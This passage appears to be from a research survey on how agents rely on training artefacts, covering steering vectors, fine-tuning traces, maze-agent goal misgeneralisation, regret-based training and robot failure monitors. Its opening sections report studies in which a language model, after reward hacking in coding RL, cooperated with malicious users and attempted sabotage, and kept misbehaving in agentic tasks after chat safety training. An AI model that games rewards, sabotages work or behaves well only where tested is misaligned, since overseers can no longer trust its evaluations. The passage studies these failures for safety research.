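A model may also respond to features that were common in training, whether or not they suggest a safety test. Automated grading could be one such feature, because developers often train models on tasks that a program can mark. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes a steering vector made from 270 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair implying an automated grader and the other a human evaluator. Steering towards the automated grader made the model behave worse in tests that included opportunities for murder and corporate espionage.

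A reader repeated the work with several vectors and scored the model's personality traits, in results reported with *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*. The original vector lowered agreeableness from 77 to 62 and raised power-seeking from 19 to 33, while a random vector gave scores of 78 and 24. A separate vector for the evaluator raised power-seeking to 42, and one for the grading criterion lowered it to 13, so the original contrast may have combined opposing influences. The reader describes the check as rushed, and a random vector is a weak control. The results suggest that something in the contrast affects the model, but not yet that the model is responding to a resemblance to its training.

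MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) report stronger evidence that behavior can depend on the format of training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic uses for its own models. The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and to attempt sabotage when working as a coding agent, though the training had not aimed at either.

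The researchers then gave the model standard safety training with chat-like prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where it used tools and worked through several steps. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

The chat format resembles the planted tags that led a small model to make needless web searches, because both accompanied the behavior that training rewarded. But agentic tasks are also longer than conversations, involve tools and offer more opportunities for sabotage, among other differences, so comparing the two does not measure reliance on the format alone. Presenting the same decision once as a question in a chat and once as a step in a coding task would better isolate the effect of the format. Even then, choosing to act is different from describing an action,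 and Abdelnabi and Salem cite earlier evidence that models comply more readily with harmful requests for actions than with harmful requests for information.

### Do traces of training drive decisions?

Researchers may be able to see what a model learned recently without knowing which signs to test. Minder and colleagues studied 33 models after narrow fine-tuning on a single subject or habit. Some had learned false facts about baking cakes, for example, and others had trained on risky financial advice. One had learned to prefer cats from training only on sequences of numbers.

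The researchers gave each fine-tuned model and its original version the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text, unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's activity in the middle layer from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences:

δ = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning)

They then translated δ into words by inserting it into a prompt and recording which words the model predicted. For the cat-loving model, these words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Adding a multiple of δ during normal use also made the models produce text similar to their fine-tuning data.

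To test how informative these traces were, the researchers asked another language model to work out what each fine-tuned model had learned. It identified the general subject in 91% of cases when it had the traces and five chances to question the fine-tuned model, compared with 39% when it had 50 chances but no traces. Ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace, so the method may work well only for unusually narrow training.

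Being able to read these traces in a model does not establish that the model acts on them. The steering result shows that a trace can affect what a model writes, but the researchers used the largest multiple that still produced coherent text. Like the large edits to the maze network, this exaggerates whatever influence the trace normally has.

Another experiment used the trace at its natural strength. The researchers replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activity that lay along δ with the corresponding activity from the original model:

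h′ = P × h before fine-tuning + (I − P) × h after fine-tuning, where P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖²

The fine-tuned models then predicted their fine-tuning texts less accurately. Two of the three models in this test also predicted ordinary text better, which suggests the trace is a form of overfitting. Replacing activity along control directions had almost no effect on prediction accuracy for the fine-tuning texts.

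The network therefore uses the trace, at least to predict words. But the experiment measured average prediction error, not decisions. A constant bias towards words about baking could improve predictions of baking texts without ever changing which tool an agent calls.

Some evidence also suggests that the trace can weaken much more than the trained behaviour does. When Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, even one unrelated text for every ten on the subject weakened the traces substantially. One model also learned the false facts less well, but this loss was much smaller in the other two, which could retain most of what they had learned with a much weaker trace. The strength of a trace is therefore a poor measure of how much training changed a model's behaviour.

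This matters for Hua and colleagues' experiment because narrow fine-tuning could create a dependence that is unusually strong and easier to steer than one from broader training. Their vector came from the original model, so it did not rely on a trace of the fine-tuning, but the dependence it suppressed may still have been artificially simple. To test whether traces affect decisions, researchers could apply Minder and colleagues' replacement while an agent works on tasks unrelated to its fine-tuning, and count how often its choices change.

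## Can the dependence be predicted from how the agent was trained?

All the methods so far need a trained agent to test. If developers could predict from an agent's training history which features it will rely on, they could compare training plans before carrying them out. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young tried to make such predictions for agents that navigate small mazes.

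Each agent sees an 8-by-8 maze as an image. It earns 1 point for reaching a goal object and loses 0.1 points for each step that doesn't reach it. The goals combine three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 goals, then trained eight copies of each agent further, one on each of the eight red or black goals. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in total.

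An agent that trains on a red cross never has to choose between red objects and crosses. To see which feature it follows, the researchers placed it in mazes with two objects, such as a red diamond and a blue cross. They added a new colour and two new shapes to make 24 objects, which form 276 pairs. For each pair, they ran 100 episodes and recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

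### Turning choices into scores

The researchers summarised each agent's choices with Elo scores, a system best known for rating chess players. Each object receives a score V, and

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A lead of 200 points means the agent chooses A 76% of the time, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. The researchers set the score for reaching neither object to zero, so a negative score means the agent is more likely to reach neither object than to reach that one.

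Scores like these can describe an agent only if its choices are consistent. If it usually chose A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores would fit. The researchers fitted scores to three-quarters of the pairs, used them to predict the rest, and repeated this until they had held out every pair once. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs. This figure covers 298 agents, 190 of which were additional agents that trained with an unrewarded distractor object in at least one stage. Training did not require this consistency, since each maze contained only one rewarded object.

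To compare features, the researchers averaged the scores of all objects with a given colour or shape. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but this depended on the shape. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the least influence of any training feature.

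Early goals left lasting preferences. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and limited what it learned about the new feature. For example, an agent that trained on a red diamond and then a red cross became more attracted to red, but much less attracted to crosses than an agent that trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably.

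### Simulating training with ten numbers

Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients to predict these preferences. The agent's network has 4.8 million parameters, but the method represents what the agent values with just ten numbers and simulates how training changes them:

1. Describe each object with a list, φ, that has one entry for each of the four colours and six shapes. The entries for the object's own colour and shape are 1, and the others are 0.
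2. Calculate the object's value as V = φ · Sw. Here w is the list of ten numbers that training changes, and S is a table of fixed numbers that determines how quickly each feature gains value and how training on one feature affects the others.
3. Convert values into choices. The probability of reaching A when B is also present is e^(V_A) / (1 + e^(V_A) + e^(V_B)), where the 1 represents reaching neither.
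4. Simulate a training stage by changing w in 100 steps to increase J = p + τh(p). Here p is the probability of reaching the training goal, and h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) measures how uncertain that outcome is. The second term keeps p below 1 by an amount that depends on τ.
5. Begin any second stage with the w from the end of the first, then use the final w to predict the agent's choice for every pair.

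The researchers chose S, τ and the starting value of w to make the predictions match the observed choices as closely as possible. Together these are 57 numbers, and all the agents use the same ones.

Without a distractor, J is highest when the goal's value is 1/τ. The fitted τ was 0.698, so a stage would eventually raise the goal's value to 1.433, which corresponds to an 81% chance of reaching the goal. The goal's colour and shape share the increase in proportion to their fitted strengths, which were about 4.5 for red, 8.9 for crosses and 3.5 for diamonds. The table shows the resulting values if every feature starts at zero and training on one feature doesn't affect the others.

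| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.483 | 0.950 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 0.807 | 0 | 0.626 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.018 | 0.415 | 0.626 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.018 | 0.950 | 0.415 |

A red cross already has a value of 0.807 after training on the red diamond, because it is red. The second stage adds only the missing 0.626, so crosses gain 0.415 instead of 0.950. Diamonds keep their value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. The simulation therefore reproduces both the lasting effect of early goals and the weaker learning of new features.

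Psychologists have described a similar effect, called blocking, in animals. An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. The agents' training curves are consistent with this explanation. Reward often dropped when the goal changed, but it sometimes didn't when the new goal had a feature the agent already followed.

### Predicting the choices of new agents

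The researchers scored the predictions with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted and observed probabilities match exactly. They compared the full method with simpler versions and tested whether a method fitted to one kind of training could predict the results of another.

| Method | Held-out training plans | Two-stage agents, fitted on one-stage agents | Agents with distractors, fitted on agents without |
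|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| No effects between features | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Uses only the final stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Gives every outcome equal probability | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The full method had the lowest error in every test. Its success with two-stage agents is especially good evidence for the simulation, because the method was given no examples of how one goal affects learning of the next. But ignoring the order of the stages made little difference on held-out plans. Order can matter a great deal when two goals share a feature, but it explains little of the overall variation. Brown and Young suggest that their model may not fully capture the effect of order.

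They also report that the method identified the preferred object in 87.71% of clear-cut cases. That figure fell to 79.03% when they removed the outcome of reaching neither object and rescaled the other two probabilities. The lower figure is probably the better comparison for the Elo scores' 89.73%, since that test also predicted a choice between two objects. Researchers can therefore use an agent's training history to help predict which object it will prefer, but they can predict this more accurately from its other choices.

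The method is also much easier to use in this maze than it would be elsewhere, because the researchers knew every relevant feature in advance and had hundreds of agents for fitting the model. They tested one network design and one training algorithm, with at most two stages of training. The model assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, which may not hold for more complicated goals.

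### Agents that differ only in their random seed

Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, so some of the differences between their agents could be due to chance. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramanauskas and Şimşek examined how much the seed matters. They began with Langosco and colleagues' maze agent, which had trained on a yellow line and then usually chose a yellow gem over a red line.

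The original test was flawed because shrinking the image before giving it to the network made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed this difference in a simpler 5-by-5 maze and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds. Most still chose the yellow gem over the red line. When the line was green, however, many chose the line and others chose the gem.

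The explanation appears to be how the network receives colours. Each image reaches it as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and green grids. An agent that learned to find the yellow line in the green grid would find a green line just as easily, while one that used the red grid would detect the yellow gem instead. An apparent preference for shape or colour may therefore come from an arbitrary choice of grid during training.

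The researchers tested this idea with another 100 agents in mazes with black backgrounds. An agent's choice between a green line and a red line should show which grid it uses. This choice explained 56% of the variation in how often agents chose a yellow gem over a red line, so the grid was important but did not explain all of the variation.

A training seed can occasionally produce an unusual agent. Researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested each one on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Someone who tested only a handful of seeds would probably have missed this behaviour. For the same reason, a reliance score from one agent may not hold after retraining, even if only the seed changes.

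### Measuring disagreement between agents

Avery, Kenney and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to measure how much agents from the same training procedure differ. They trained 11 agents with each procedure and used one of them to collect 30 situations from a game. They then altered each situation, for example by removing an enemy, and recorded which action each of the other ten agents chose. The score for each situation is

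R = 1 − D / log₂ 10

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the agents' choices differ. It is 0 when all ten agents choose the same action and log₂ 10 when all ten choose different ones, so R ranges from 1 for complete agreement to 0 for complete disagreement. If five agents move left and five move right, D is 1 and R is 0.70.

This measure differs from reliance because it compares agents with each other. If each agent in the coin game always takes its most probable action, ten wall-led agents would all make the same mistake when the coin and wall conflict, so their R would be 1. A group of five wall-led and five coin-led agents would also have an R of 1 on training levels, but only 0.70 on conflict levels. A high R therefore suggests that a finding about one agent will apply to others, whether or not they rely on an artefact.

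Avery and colleagues tested eight training algorithms on three Atari games. The table shows average scores for three of the algorithms in Space Invaders after 10 million frames of training.

| Algorithm | R in original situations | R in altered situations |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.465 | 0.358 |
| Rainbow | 0.511 | 0.636 |
| VQN | 0.811 | 0.937 |

Good play did not guarantee agreement. Of these three, VQN agents agreed most but were among the worst players, while Rainbow agents played well and agreed fairly often. DQN agents had an R of almost exactly 1 after only 50,000 frames, because barely trained agents kept repeating the same default action. Altering a situation did not always reduce agreement. In the game Amidar, it raised the fully trained DQN agents' average R from 0.332 to 0.582.

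Comparing algorithms by their scores requires some care, because a low score can reflect randomness within each policy as well as differences between agents. Some policies choose actions at random according to set probabilities, and the published procedure compares the actions drawn on each trial. Ten identical agents that each moved left or right with equal probability would get an average R of only about 0.72.

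### Choosing training levels by regret

The dependence is easier to predict when training includes conflict cases, but random sampling may supply too few of them. The language-model agent that made needless searches kept its shortcut even when 20% of the questions with the cue were exceptions. More varied training seemed to produce features that were easier to interpret in CoinRun agents and more general features in robot policies, but varied training doesn't necessarily include conflict cases.

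Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to make better use of rare conflict cases by choosing levels according to the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible return. In the coin game, the wall-led agent's regret is 0.018 when the coin and wall agree and 0.881 when they conflict, so a training procedure that favours high-regret levels will repeat the conflict cases until the agent learns to handle them. The developers don't need to know in advance that the wall is the problem.

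The ideal version of this approach is minimax regret, which selects the policy whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. The researchers prove that a policy within ε of this ideal earns an average return within ε of the best possible in any new setting made up of the available levels. When the agent can see the whole level, a perfect policy has zero regret everywhere, so a policy within ε of the ideal has a regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore an average regret of at most ε on any mixture of those levels. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, because it controls only the average over the training mixture.

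*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) describes the same approach as a game between an agent and a teacher that chooses the levels. If the rewards meet certain conditions and the two reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy, the agent must be able to solve every solvable level.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two practical methods. The first samples new levels, estimates the agent's regret on them, and keeps up to 4,096 high-regret levels for training. The second, ACCEL, also edits the levels it keeps, for example by moving a wall. In the main experiments, these edits could make more conflict cases from an existing one but could not turn an ordinary level into a conflict case.

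Both methods usually selected conflict cases more often than random sampling did. In the task where the cheese usually lay in the corner, all versions prevented goal misgeneralisation when 1% of levels were conflict cases, while random sampling needed about 10%. ACCEL with exact regret calculations was robust in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 was a conflict case. Training took roughly twice as long as with random sampling, partly because the methods had to run the agent on extra levels to estimate its regret.

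Exact regret is rarely available, because calculating it requires knowing the best possible return. The researchers could compute that return for their small mazes, but they also tested an estimate that uses the highest return the agent has achieved on the level. In the task with keys and chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than random sampling. Chests were scarce in the conflict cases, so the agent seldom earned a high return there by chance. The estimate therefore made the agent's poor performance look close to the best possible, and ACCEL chose the wrong levels.

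Training on the levels where the agent's return is lowest, instead of those where its regret is highest, does not solve this problem. The lowest returns come from levels that no agent can solve, such as a maze where walls enclose the cheese, and an agent learns nothing useful from them. In the researchers' experiments, agents trained this way did not become competent on any level.

Regret also cannot reveal a conflict that never appears in the available levels. When the training mixture contained no conflict levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. The reward must also be correct on these levels, which may be hard to ensure for situations the designers did not anticipate.

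Some agents trained with regret-based methods still failed to collect the cheese when it was in certain positions. The researchers tested agents in one maze with the cheese in 122 different places, and those trained with the more advanced methods generally collected it from more of them.

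## Do the measurements predict failure in a new setting?

Predicting that an agent will fail in a new setting because of a training artefact involves three separate claims: that the agent uses the feature, that the feature's link with reward is different in the new setting, and that the agent's performance will fall as a result. Counterfactual pairs and patching provide evidence that an agent uses a feature. Developers usually want to know whether its performance will fall, and a fair test of that prediction has four steps:

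1. Measure the agent's reliance on the feature before running it in the new setting.
2. State which agents or situations should do worse there, and by how much.
3. Change the setting and record performance.
4. Check whether reliance predicted the results better than something simpler, such as the agent's training score or a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs.

The last step matters because many agents do worse on unfamiliar inputs, whatever features they rely on. In the coin game, reliance on the wall would predict which of the two agents will usually fail, but the training score and the unfamiliarity of the levels would not. The Breakout colour test by Beylier and colleagues came close to this standard but covered only one game.

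### A learned reward that changed without doing harm

Designers cannot always write down the reward they want, so they sometimes train a network to estimate it from examples. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* trained such networks on correct rewards, then used saliency maps to predict when changes to an environment would alter the networks' outputs.

In one environment, an agent moves around a small grid and earns 1 point for covering a goal block, which appears in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The saliency maps showed that the network's output depended mainly on the image after each move. The researchers guessed that the network gave a reward whenever no goal block was visible, since an agent standing on the block hides it. To support this guess, they edited the block out of the images and found that the output was close to 1 even though the agent had not reached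 it.

They then built an environment with goal blocks in both corners.

| Situation | True reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| One block, agent elsewhere | 0 | About 0 |
| One block, agent on it | 1 | About 1 |
| Two blocks, agent elsewhere | 0 | Slightly below 0 |
| Two blocks, agent on one | 1 | About 0 |

The network still used the visibility of goal blocks in the new environment, where the link between visibility and reward had changed because one block stays in view when the agent reaches the other. Yet agents trained there on the network's output earned almost the same return as agents trained on the true reward. This is probably because reaching a block still produced a higher output than being anywhere else, so the best behaviour was the same.

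A different change could have been disastrous. The researchers imagine an object that removes every goal block when the agent reaches it. The network would reward the agent for going to this object, but the agent would earn nothing under the true reward.

They found a similar gap between output and performance in two Atari games. In Seaquest, the maps highlighted the on-screen score, which changes as soon as the player earns a point. In Breakout, the score changes one step too late to reveal the reward, and the maps highlighted the ball instead. Consistent with the maps, hiding the score made the Seaquest network's output much noisier and left the Breakout network's output unchanged. The table shows the returns of agents trained with and without the score on screen.

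| Game and reward used in training | Score shown | Score hidden | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, learned reward | 141.9 | 90.1 | −37% |
| Seaquest, learned reward | 712 | 540 | −24% |
| Breakout, true reward | 360.3 | 258.5 | −28% |
| Seaquest, true reward | 1,746 | 934 | −47% |

Returns for agents trained on the learned reward fell less in Seaquest, where the network's output had changed, than in Breakout, where it had not. Returns also fell for agents trained on the true reward, so hiding the score may have affected training in other ways. The results have no error margins, and some of the differences could be due to chance.

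The researchers conclude that these maps flag many harmless changes because they weight all changes in output equally. Multiplying all the rewards by ten changes the outputs but not the best policy. But a small change that swaps the values of the two best outcomes can change what an agent does.

### Comparing explanations of old and new data

Once a model is in use, developers often don't know which of its outputs are correct, because nobody has labelled the new data. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, suggest monitoring how much each feature contributes to the model's outputs. They measure this with Shapley values, an attribution method whose scores add up to the difference between one output and the model's average output. The procedure has four steps:

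1. Calculate the attributions for held-out data from the original setting and for the new data.
2. Train a classifier to tell the two sets of attributions apart.
3. Calculate the classifier's AUC, the probability that it gives a random new example a higher score than a random old one. An AUC of 0.5 means it cannot tell them apart.
4. If the AUC is higher, inspect the classifier's weights to see which features now contribute differently.

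The researchers compared this method with classifiers trained on the raw inputs or on the model's outputs. Shifting a feature that the model did not use changed the inputs but not the attributions, so monitoring attributions avoided a false alarm. In another example, the model added two features, one ranging from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2. Swapping these ranges left the distribution of outputs the same but changed the attributions.

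That second shift would not reduce the model's accuracy if the correct answer were still the sum of the two features. The method can also miss shifts that do reduce accuracy. If a feature's link with the correct answer changes while the inputs stay the same, the attributions stay the same too. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that without labels their method cannot detect this kind of change or predict a loss of accuracy.

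The method could even miss the conflict cases in the coin game, because Mougan and colleagues used linear classifiers. In the wall-led agent's formula, the coin contributes +1 or −1 and the wall +3 or −3. The two contributions have the same sign in training and opposite signs in conflict levels. If each object is on each side equally often, no linear classifier can separate these patterns. A more flexible classifier could detect the change.

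Mougan and colleagues also tried the method on American census data. They trained a model on Californians in 2014 to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes, then applied it to other places in 2018. The explanation shift was largest for Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to it. Developers can use this result to decide where to look for problems, but it measures a change in the model's behaviour, not a loss of accuracy. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes the same approach with a second attribution method, LIME. The experiments used tables of named features, so they don't show how well the approach would work for an agent that sees images.

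### Detecting robot failures from internal activity

Robotics researchers can usually see whether a run succeeded, so they can train a failure detector on past runs. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on successful and failed runs of some tasks and tests it on others. At each step, the network turns activity from the last layer of a vision-language-action model into a failure score.

Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold, using the scores of earlier successful runs to limit false alarms. If the limit is 10%, at most 10% of new successful runs should trigger an alarm. The guarantee assumes the new runs come from the same distribution as the earlier ones, which may not be true in a new setting.

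Across four combinations of policy and simulator, the better version of the detector had an average AUC of 0.780 on new tasks. The AUC is the probability that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one. The best method that simply compared new activity with stored activity from earlier runs had an AUC of 0.739. In two of the four combinations, methods that sampled several possible actions at each step and checked their consistency did slightly better than the detector.

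Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, tested whether a detector needs internal activity. Robot policies often plan several movements ahead and replan before finishing, so consecutive plans overlap. Their detector uses the disagreement between overlapping plans, the size of the planned movements, the elapsed time and a description of the task. The table gives the average AUC for four combinations of policy and simulator, calculated from only the first quarter of each run.

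| Detector | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity, the simpler network from *SAFE* | 0.765 | 0.648 |
| Similarity to stored internal activity | 0.657 | 0.535 |
| Planned actions, Huang and colleagues | 0.760 | 0.738 |

The detectors based on internal activity and on planned actions did equally well on familiar tasks, but on new tasks the internal-activity detector lost about 12 points and the planned-action detector only 2. Huang and colleagues think the internal activity mixes the appearance of the scene with the policy's behaviour, so a detector trained on it overfits to the training tasks. If they are right, a failure detector can depend on its training setting just as a policy can. *Tri-Info* (2026), which proposes another detector, also reports that none of the existing methods it tested was consistently reliable in new settings.

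Unfamiliar activity is an imperfect sign of failure too. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA-FAIL* that a robot can succeed in an unfamiliar state and fail in one that looks ordinary. They measured how far the policy's last-layer activity was from its activity on the training data and, separately, how much consecutive plans disagreed. Neither method needs examples of failure. They scored both by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a detector catches more failures with fewer false alarms.

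On a physical robot handling blocks with the policy π0.5, plan disagreement scored 0.95 and unfamiliarity 0.73. On a drawer task with another policy, X-VLA, unfamiliarity scored higher, at 0.90 against 0.83. Raising an alarm when either measure was high scored 0.81 on the block task and 0.91 on the drawer task, so the combination was more dependable across tasks but not always best.

### When the length of a run reveals the outcome

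A detector can also score well just by picking up on how long a run lasts. Many simulators stop a run as soon as the robot succeeds and let a failing run continue to the time limit. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports an experiment in which successful runs took a median of 13 planning steps and failed ones 28. The number of steps alone predicted failure perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. When the researchers scored their detectors on only the first five steps, which every run reached, the AUCs were between 0.444 and 0.629. Run length should therefore be one of the simple predictors that a detector has to beat.

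Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) made some of these checks in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. They trained sparse autoencoders on robot policies without averaging over tokens, then matched features to a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". They accepted a name only if the concept was true at least 90% of the time when the feature was active in new runs. They found many features that kept their meaning in new situations, and argue that averaging over tokens is part of the reason Swann and colleagues found so few general features.

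For each named feature, the monitor records whether it is active, how often it has been active over three recent periods, and how often it has switched on or off. A logistic regression combines these numbers into a failure score. In simulation with π0.5, this monitor had an AUC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for a monitor that used all the activity in the layer. It also caught more failures than the full-layer monitor (99% vs. 95%) and had fewer false alarms (3% vs. 6%).

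The researchers compared their monitor with a rule that raises an alarm once a run has lasted longer than 95% of successful ones. The rule took 49 to 158 steps to respond after a failure began, while the monitor took 10 to 28. The monitor therefore does more than track run length, but this comparison measured only delay, so run length alone might still produce a similar AUC. In another simulator, the researchers scored only the opening frames, where run length gave no information. The monitor's AUC was 0.72 for ringing a bell and 0.58 for lifting a pot. Most of the pot failures happened later in the run, so a monitor limited to the opening frames could not have detected them.

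Results on a physical robot were weaker. The AUC was 0.70 for a stove task and 0.60 for stacking cups, and both margins of error included 0.5, the value expected by chance. The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, which left little failing behavior to detect.

Even an accurate alarm may not identify the cause of a failure. A language model turned the monitor's record into a short diagnosis, which named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. In π0.5, when the researchers forced a feature named for movement in one direction to stay active, the share of steps in that direction fell from 36% to 6%. A feature can thus reliably indicate a movement without promoting it.

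These alarms usually come after a failure has begun, so they detect failures more than they predict them. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) uses labels better suited to prediction. It marks the steps shortly before the robot first drops something, handles the wrong object or stops making progress, and trains a linear probe to recognise them. It also includes a baseline that measures disagreement between actions without using internal activity. Both kinds of monitor still need data from the run, but a developer deciding whether to deploy a robot needs a prediction before the run starts.

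### Accepting a weakness only if it improves a prediction

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Failures to Learnable Worlds*, predict success from properties of the environment, many of which are available before a run starts. They studied three agents that search simulated houses for an object. A language model compared 15 successful and 15 failed episodes and proposed features that might explain the difference, each written as a short program. The researchers calculated each feature for a larger set of episodes and accepted it only if it met four criteria:

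- **Coverage:** The program works for at least 95% of episodes, and the feature varies between them.
- **Non-redundancy:** Its rank correlation with every feature already accepted is below 0.85 in size.
- **Predictiveness:** The agent's success rate differs by at least 10 percentage points between the third of episodes with the lowest values and the third with the highest, with p < 0.05. When the researchers set the cut-offs on 70% of episodes, the remaining 30% must show a difference of at least 5 points in the same direction.
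- **Incremental value:** Adding the feature to a logistic regression that uses the accepted features raises the AUC for predicting success by at least 0.01 on held-out episodes.

The last criterion excludes features that predict failure only by repeating known information. For example, if path length and the number of rooms already give an AUC of 0.70, a new feature has to raise it to at least 0.71. This threshold is low, and the researchers keep testing new proposals on the same episodes, so a weak feature could eventually pass by chance. But chance is unlikely to explain the main weaknesses they found, because those are too large.

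| Agent | Main weakness | Difference in success (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained by reinforcement learning | Target visible from few places in its room | 28.5 |
| Uni-NaVid, a video-based navigation model | Target out of sight for much of the route | 37.3 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash, a general vision-language model | Target out of sight for much of the route | 37.6 |

These differences, like the gap between worst-group and average error, don't necessarily come from reliance on an artefact. A long route with the target out of sight may be hard for any agent. The researchers also validated the features on episodes from ProcTHOR, the same simulator they had used to identify them.

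There is some evidence that the weaknesses matter outside ProcTHOR, but not yet in a new setting. It comes from a second simulator, HM3D, where the agent tested, Uni-NaVid, had originally trained. After one round of further training on ProcTHOR episodes that targeted its weakness, Uni-NaVid's success rate in HM3D rose from 69.2% to 71.4%. After training on episodes it had previously failed, the rate was 69.0%. A more direct test would use the feature to predict which HM3D episodes an agent will fail before running it there.

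Researchers could also apply the incremental criterion to reliance scores. They would first predict failures in new settings from training scores and the unfamiliarity of the inputs, then add each agent's reliance on a feature multiplied by the change in that feature's link with reward. If this raised the AUC for agents and settings not used to fit the predictions, the reliance scores would contain information about failure that the first two predictors lacked.

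## What can be done once a dependence is found?

Once researchers find that a policy depends on a training artefact, they can change the agent's inputs, its internal activity, its training levels or its reward. Each of these changes also tests the diagnosis. If the feature was an artefact, removing it should improve the agent's choices in conflict cases and do little harm to its performance elsewhere once the agent has adapted.

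In the coin game, a developer can remove the wall by setting its variable to 0. The table shows how likely the wall-led agent is to move correctly after this and other changes.

| Change to the wall-led agent (1, 3) | Coin and wall agree | Coin and wall conflict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.982 | 0.119 |
| Remove the wall | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Remove the wall, then retrain until the coin's weight is 4 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
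| Remove the coin by mistake | 0.953 | 0.047 |

Removing the wall greatly improves accuracy in conflict cases but lowers it on ordinary levels, because the wall was useful evidence there and the agent gives the coin little weight. An immediate loss on ordinary levels therefore doesn't refute the diagnosis. If the loss remains after retraining, the wall may have carried information the agent cannot get elsewhere. Anyone who checked only ordinary levels would wrongly prefer removing the coin.

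### Deleting a concept by name

Removing a feature is easiest when the policy's inputs have names. A concept bottleneck is a stage in a model that passes on only a list of quantities people can understand, such as an object's position. Delfosse and colleagues built readable Pong agents with two of these stages, one for objects and one for the relations between them. A small neural network learns to choose actions from the relations, and the researchers then train a decision tree to imitate it.

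A person can delete any object, property, relation or action before training. Deleting the opponent's paddle removed the Pong shortcut. The agent improved in the conflict case and its average score in the normal game barely changed, as we would expect if the diagnosis were correct. The researchers also deleted several other concepts, such as colours, but this is unlikely to explain why the agent could now play against an invisible opponent.

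They gave agents similar guidance in eight other games. In Kangaroo and Skiing, it included an extra reward.

| Game | Ordinary network | Readable agent, no guidance | Readable agent with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 |

The fall in Boxing suggests that some of the concepts the researchers removed as unimportant were useful. The removed concepts included the boxers' previous positions and speeds, without which the agent probably couldn't tell how its opponent was moving. Restoring the concepts one at a time would show which mattered.

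In Kangaroo, the problem was the reward. The player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Agents given an extra reward for moving towards the joey completed the level. An extra reward can also introduce a new problem. In Skiing, the player has to pass between pairs of flags, and the first extra reward, which depended on the distance to the flags, produced an agent that stopped between them. The researchers had to add a reward for speed.

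These agents receive their lists of objects from the game's memory, which a robot with a camera would not have. The researchers simulated a less reliable source by hiding 5% of the objects and adding errors of a few pixels to object positions. Among agents that chose actions with a neural network, only those playing Kangaroo did noticeably worse. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) builds such agents from components trained without supervision. Delfosse's team warns that concepts learned this way may not match human ones, which would make it harder to know what to delete.

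### Reading the rule from a decision tree

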